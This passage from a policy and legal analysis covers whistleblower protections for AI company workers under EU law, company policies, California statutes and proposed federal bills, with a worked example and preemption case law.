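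Protection also varies by country, because workers rely on the national laws that implement the Directive. Every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found several of these laws deficient, including in their protection against retaliation. Countries differ in how they treat anonymous reports and how far they allow public disclosure. Some may be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws, and Ireland had not designated an authority to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote.

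An employee in San Francisco would gain little from the Directive, even if their company sells its models across Europe. According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship. That includes someone in the United States with a European employment contract and someone based in Europe with an American one, but not someone working in the United States under an American contract.

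That employee could still use the AI Office's tool, but if the company identified and fired them, they would have to rely on American law. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among its recipients, and the federal bill does not mention them, so the employee would be safer reporting to an American authority.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice to help providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.3 of its safety chapter calls for signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) lists examples from the measure, including telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it readily available, "such as by publishing it on their website". Publishing the policy on a website is only a suggestion, so a company could probably comply with this part of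 the code by posting it on an internal site.

### What AI companies have promised

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter to AI companies. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked the companies to:

- make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not withhold vested pay because of such criticism
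- provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements, and expanded it in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report concerns to a manager, to the compliance, legal or human resources team, or to an "Integrity Line" that lets the company exchange messages with anonymous whistleblowers.

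OpenAI staff may raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This threshold is much lower than SB 53's or the federal bill's. OpenAI forbids retaliation and lets staff contact government agencies or Congress without telling the company first.

OpenAI handles safety concerns less rigorously than misconduct. It investigates misconduct and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation.

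The main text of the policy does not mention non-disparagement agreements. It lists media leaks as misconduct, and only an EU appendix explains when the law may protect disclosure to the media. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through an outside system. Reports go to the executive in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic treats such reports as legally protected from retaliation and promises internal and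 external reviews of compliance with the policy.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two further channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. In July 2024, Anthropic also publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by November 2025. Google's and Meta's general codes of conduct describe reporting channels and forbid retaliation. Meta's code also refers to a separate whistleblower policy that the public cannot access. xAI has said its employees can report "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. Neither the institute's comparison nor AIWI's includes Microsoft.

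Employees at Google DeepMind are still disputing a non-disparagement clause that many of its London staff had to accept as a condition of employment. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, where some openly criticized it. One employee told the Post that the clause was meant to intimidate people, even "if it's not enforceable".

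According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires. Researchers want it to change the old contracts too. The EU Directive does not help staff in London because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

### How the policies compare

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign urging AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 signatories joined. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates transparency at three levels. A company at Level 0 discloses only that it has a policy, while one at Level 1 publishes the policy. Level 2 requires evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and any complaints of retaliation. None of the six companies AIWI rates has reached Level 2.

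Many insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company, which it does not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) measures quality as well as openness. It scores eight companies from 0 to 10 on criteria in five categories. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, drew on public documents and on a company questionnaire, part of which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Three Chinese companies scored 0.5 or less overall. The other five scored as follows in November 2025:

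| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting channels and coverage** | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| **Protection against retaliation** | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| **Investigations** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Governance and quality checks** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Provisions specific to AI safety** | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall** | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

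Google came first without publishing its policy, so its result depends heavily on what it told the institute. It received 7 out of 10 for exempting safety reports from confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. A year later, its staff protested about their own agreements. The low scores for investigations are more convincing, because companies had little reason to understate how well they handle reports. Anthropic and OpenAI might score higher now, since both published new policies after the assessment.

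AIWI and outside experts compared OpenAI's 2024 policy on raising concerns with international standards and the EU Directive, and made 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical.

OpenAI's new policy still offers no way to appeal the outcome of a report. It also doesn't mention the monthly updates to whistleblowers and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though the company must provide them anyway.

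### What happens if a company breaks its own policy

Workers can usually enforce very little of a company's internal policies. According to AIWI, such policies create legal rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", which means they can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid.

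A worker whose employer broke its promise not to retaliate would normally need to rely on a statute. In California, section 1102.5 protects reports of violations regardless of company policy. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it also forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent whistleblowing. The broken promise could still be evidence, since a departure from the company's normal procedure may suggest that the report influenced the decision to dismiss the worker.

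Workers who rely on a broad company policy face the greatest risk. An OpenAI engineer outside the safety team could use the company's channel to report a danger that breaks no law, and then have no claim if the company fired them for it. Companies could fix this by stating that their policies create enforceable rights. AIWI includes such a statement in its criteria for Level 1.

Internal policies are still worth having, because most people raise concerns at work first. AIWI cites SEC figures from 2021 showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had raised their concerns internally first. Colleagues often have the technical knowledge to judge a safety concern, and the company can act on it faster than a regulator.

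AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 public companies. It found that companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines. The reports may not have prevented the fines, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws.

Critics of internal channels point to retaliation. According to AIWI, 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers start internally anyway, so this figure is weaker evidence against internal channels than it seems. A better reason for caution is that the company controls the process. AIWI quotes a National Whistleblower Center warning that company lawyers who receive a report must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

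OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how much can depend on a policy's wording. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) recounts that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with independent evaluators. Two days later, the company fired the researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for such an evaluator.

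OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the reason OpenAI gave was too much contact with outside safety organizations.

The facts are in dispute, and Koch, as AIWI's founder, is not neutral. But even if the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI's policy might not have protected them. It allows reports to government bodies but does not mention independent evaluators, and it treats unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It also does not include the promise, requested in the 2024 letter, to let staff take concerns to an independent expert organization.

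## Where do the rules overlap, and could federal law displace the states'?

Safety staff employed in California can already rely on two state laws, and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would sometimes give them a third claim. Contractors and outside evaluators have far less protection. The bill would probably leave the state protections in place. Broader federal AI bills are a greater threat to those protections because they would override state safety rules that workers can now report violations of.

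### One broken promise, five workers

Suppose a large frontier developer in California promises in its published safety framework to check whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A tester learns that the company released a model without finishing those checks and tells the state Attorney General. A month later, the tester loses their job. The company has broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous.

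If the tester's job at the company includes assessing such risks, the tester is a covered employee. Both SB 53 and section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protect the report.

The federal bill would not always add to this. It covers breaches of federal law, so a breach of SB 53 alone would not count. The tester would need a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Evidence that the model gave real help with weapons and that managers ignored it would be enough. If the company finished the checks a week late and found nothing, the tester would probably have no federal claim.

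The tester could also try to identify a federal violation. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the commission has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. A broken promise about safety might also count as deception.

A tester who checks the same model only for coding errors would probably be an ordinary employee. Section 1102.5 would still protect the report, because it concerns a violation of law. Gitau and colleagues point out that another California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report. For this report, the ordinary employee is therefore about as well protected as the covered one. Covered status would matter if the tester had reported a danger that broke no rule.

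Neither California statute would protect an independent contractor. The federal bill would, but only if the missed checks also involved a danger or a federal violation.

A tester employed by an outside evaluator in California could use section 1102.5 against the evaluator, because the violation need not be the employer's own. Neither California law nor the federal bill would stop the developer from ending the evaluator's access. Congress has dealt with a similar problem in government contracting through a 2013 law, cited by Gitau and colleagues, that protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing.

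A tester with a French contract in the company's Paris office would have to present the report differently, because the EU Directive does not cover breaches of California law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so the missed checks might also break European law. If the tester reasonably believed they did, the Directive would protect a report to the AI Office.

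American law would probably not help the Paris tester. Courts presume that federal statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress says otherwise. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court applied that presumption to the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley.

| The tester's position | Existing protection | What the federal bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered employee** | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Another claim, if the case also involves an unaddressed danger or a federal violation |
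| **Ordinary employee** | Section 1102.5 | Another claim, on the same condition |
| **Independent contractor** | None under these California laws | A first claim, on the same condition |
| **Outside evaluator's employee** | Section 1102.5, against the evaluator only | Another claim against the evaluator, on the same condition |
| **Employee in an EU country** | National law under the Directive, if the missed checks may also breach the AI Act | Probably nothing |

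### Should the federal bill cover state AI law?

Gitau and colleagues would extend the definition of an AI violation to include breaches of state law as it relates to developing, deploying or using AI. They would also add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of those who can receive reports. They argue that states are writing AI rules faster than Congress, so the gap between what is illegal and what federal law lets workers report may grow.

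The precedent they cite is the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation" but applies only to federal employees. The federal whistleblower law for bank employees is a closer match because it binds private banks and also covers possible violations of any law or regulation.

Gitau and colleagues concede that the change would complicate the law but do not explain how. Labor Department investigators would have to deal with AI statutes from many states. The reasonable-belief standard would make that manageable, because investigators would not have to decide whether the company had actually broken the state law. Protection would also vary by state, which would weaken one of the main reasons for having a federal law.

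The proposal would also protect reports of many minor breaches, because state AI laws cover matters such as chatbot notices and political deepfakes. Congress could avoid this by adding only state laws on catastrophic risk. That would still cover the tester's report, and investigators would have far fewer statutes to learn.

The greatest obstacle may be political. Obernolte, who sponsors the whistleblower bill in the House, has also written bills to override state AI laws. If Congress passed one of them, a reference to state AI law would lose much of its effect.

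### Would the bill itself displace state law?

Congress can preempt state law expressly, or by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. State law also gives way if complying with both state and federal law is impossible, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The whistleblower bill has neither a preemption clause nor a savings clause, so a court would have to infer what Congress intended.

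The leading case is *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained about radioactive contamination and lost her job. The Labor Department dismissed her federal whistleblower complaint because she filed it too late. She then sued under state law for emotional distress, and the company argued that the federal nuclear whistleblower law barred her claim.

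The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a federal remedy does not by itself imply that Congress meant to remove state ones. It also rejected the argument that a state claim would undermine the short federal deadline. Federal law largely occupies the field of nuclear safety, but the Court found that her claim affected safety decisions too indirectly to fall within that field.

The nuclear whistleblower law had no savings clause at the time (Congress added one in 1992), so *English* is a close precedent for the AI bill. It suggests that a worker who missed the bill's 90-day deadline could still sue under state law.

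Aviation cases are also relevant because the AI bill borrows the airline whistleblower procedure. Federal law bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In *Botz v. Omni Air International* (2002), the Eighth Circuit appeals court held that this provision barred a flight attendant's state whistleblower claims. The court treated the federal whistleblower program for airline workers as further evidence that Congress wanted to displace state claims.

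Other appeals courts disagreed in *Branche v. AirTran Airways* (2003) and *Gary v. Air Group* (2005). The Eighth Circuit overruled *Botz* in *Watson v. Air Methods* (2017), a case about a flight paramedic who said the company had fired him for reporting safety violations. If an express preemption clause that broad does not cover state retaliation claims, a bill with no such clause is very unlikely to displace them.

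The appeals court that covers California, however, held in *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014) that federal aviation safety law displaced a flight engineer's state retaliation claims, because deciding them would have intruded on federal standards for pilots' fitness. No comparable body of federal law exists for AI. If Congress created one, employers could cite *Ventress* in disputes over whether a model was safe to release.

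An employer's best argument that the current bill preempts state law is that its drafters copied much of the money-laundering statute but left out its savings clause. Given *English*, the omission is weak evidence of an intent to preempt, but workers could still have to spend time and pay legal fees to fight the argument. Adding the clause would settle the question.

Even with a savings clause, the new federal remedy could lead some state courts to reject claims that they would now allow. These courts let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy only when no statute provides an adequate remedy.

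### How parallel claims would work

A worker could bring state and federal claims over the same dismissal, because the bill does not require a choice between them. Federal railroad law, by contrast, bars workers from seeking protection under two laws for the same act of retaliation.

A California employee could sue under state law immediately, but might have to wait 180 days to take the federal claim to court. A federal court could then hear both claims together. If the state case reached a final judgment first, the employer might argue that the judgment barred the federal claim, so a careful lawyer would try to combine the cases or ask the state court to pause its case.

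A worker who had signed an arbitration agreement might have to argue the state claim before an arbitrator and the federal claim in court, because the bill's ban on forced arbitration would not cover the state claim.

If the tester won both claims, they could not collect both awards for the same loss. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that courts should prevent double recovery. If the tester lost $200,000 in pay, a court might award $200,000 under California law and $400,000 under the federal bill, but the tester would receive $400,000 in total, plus any damages for other harm. Some California claims also allow punitive damages. If a court saw those and the doubled part of the federal award as punishment for the same act, it might make the tester choose between them.

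### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would combine whistleblower protection with preemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) keeps most of the original whistleblower bill in section 113, including its remedies and the procedure that imposes the 90-day deadline, but changes what workers may report.

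Section 113 defines an AI violation as only a breach of federal law. It drops security vulnerabilities and the failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal employees, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) and (9).

The first of those paragraphs protects reports of any violation of law and of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has responded to the danger. The second protects people who help with another person's complaint or refuse an order that would break the law. If the draft extends these protections to AI workers, it would fix the original bill's problem with first warnings. It would also cover the tester's report of a breach of SB 53 alone and provide two other protections that Gitau and colleagues want.

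A company could argue that a private worker's report is never a disclosure "under" a law for government employees. The better reading is that the draft takes from that law the subjects a protected report can cover, because otherwise the words would have almost no effect in a section about AI workers. But a worker deciding whether to come forward should not have to depend on that argument, and listing the subjects in the draft would be clearer.

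Section 121 would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and rules on what happens after deployment.

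California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would remain in force because they are general laws. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is less secure because it applies only to companies that train frontier models. A developer could argue that it is aimed at model development, which is the target of preemption according to the draft's findings.

California would have the better argument. A ban on retaliation regulates how a company treats its workers, not how it trains or evaluates models. "Specifically regulating" is also narrower than the "related to" wording in the aviation cases, and even that broader wording did not cover the paramedic's claim in *Watson*.

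SB 53's safety duties would be more vulnerable to federal preemption. The missed weapons checks were due before release, so the state could probably no longer enforce a duty to carry them out. The tester could then report a violation only if the company had also broken another law, such as one of the federal draft's own rules on transparency and outside audits. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so those rules would replace some of the protection workers lost.

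The whistleblower section has no expiry date, but the preemption and audit sections would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. One safety group objected that the plan does too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want uniform standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting instead of rules that vary by state.

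The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let members of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could ignore those from the public. The bill contains no whistleblower protections, so nothing in it would stop a company from firing an employee for making a report.

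The bill also relies on outside evaluators without protecting their staff. The largest developers would have to hire licensed organizations to assess their safety measures, and those organizations would have to alert the government to imminent catastrophic risks. The bill would shield the organizations from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, but it would not protect an evaluator they fired for insisting on a warning.

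Its preemption clause has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure by developers, outside audits and incident reporting. "New" could mean duties that states adopt after the Act passes, which would spare SB 53, or any duties beyond the federal ones.

SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive either reading, because an employee's report is not a disclosure by the developer. The monthly updates that SB 53 requires developers to give employees who use the internal channel are more likely to be displaced. The bill's definition of disclosure includes information a developer gives to any "other person", including an employee, about how it manages catastrophic risks.

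In the worked example, the FRONTIER Act would make the missed checks a federal violation, because it would require large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks. If Congress also passed the whistleblower bill, a report of those missed checks by the tester or a contractor would count as reporting an AI violation, even without proof of danger.

The federal rules would give developers at least a year to adopt a framework, but the preemption clause would apply as soon as the Act became law. If courts read the clause to override SB 53's framework duties, workers could face a year in which a developer that broke its framework violated neither state nor federal safety law. Congress could prevent this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

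### The Senate draft and the executive order

Senators have negotiated a separate proposal that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which names the negotiators as John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Klobuchar also cosponsors the whistleblower bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the proposal would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some models.

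The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it is unclear how the proposal would affect state whistleblower rules. The design duty could help workers if the whistleblower bill also passed, because ignoring a catastrophic risk might then break federal law, and a worker could report it as a violation. The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

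President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. He also directed officials to identify burdensome state laws and to use some federal broadband funding as leverage against states that have them.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court displaces it. The order pays particular attention to state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. SB 53's publication duties could be challenged on that ground, but its ban on retaliation is much less vulnerable because it does not require companies to publish anything.

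### One national rule or a federal minimum?

Supporters of a single national rule argue that developers sell the same models everywhere and should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and argues that any federal framework should preempt state law. Uniformity could also benefit workers, since a tester would not lose protection by moving to another state.

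This argument is stronger for safety testing than for whistleblowing. Two states could demand incompatible tests of the same model, but a company that doesn't retaliate against whistleblowers complies with every state's ban on retaliation. Different requirements for notices and internal channels create some costs, though these are small for companies that spend billions of dollars training models.

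A federal minimum would protect workers in every state and let states go further. Federal employment law often works this way, as with the minimum wage. A federal minimum would give contractors a federal claim and preserve the parts of California law that are stronger than the bill, such as protection for a covered employee's first warning.

Congress could also set a single national rule for safety testing but only a minimum for whistleblower protection that states could exceed. Any preemption clause would then need to exempt state anti-retaliation laws, including those like SB 53 that apply only to AI developers. The exceptions for general laws in the June draft and the FRONTIER Act do not clearly cover such AI-specific laws.
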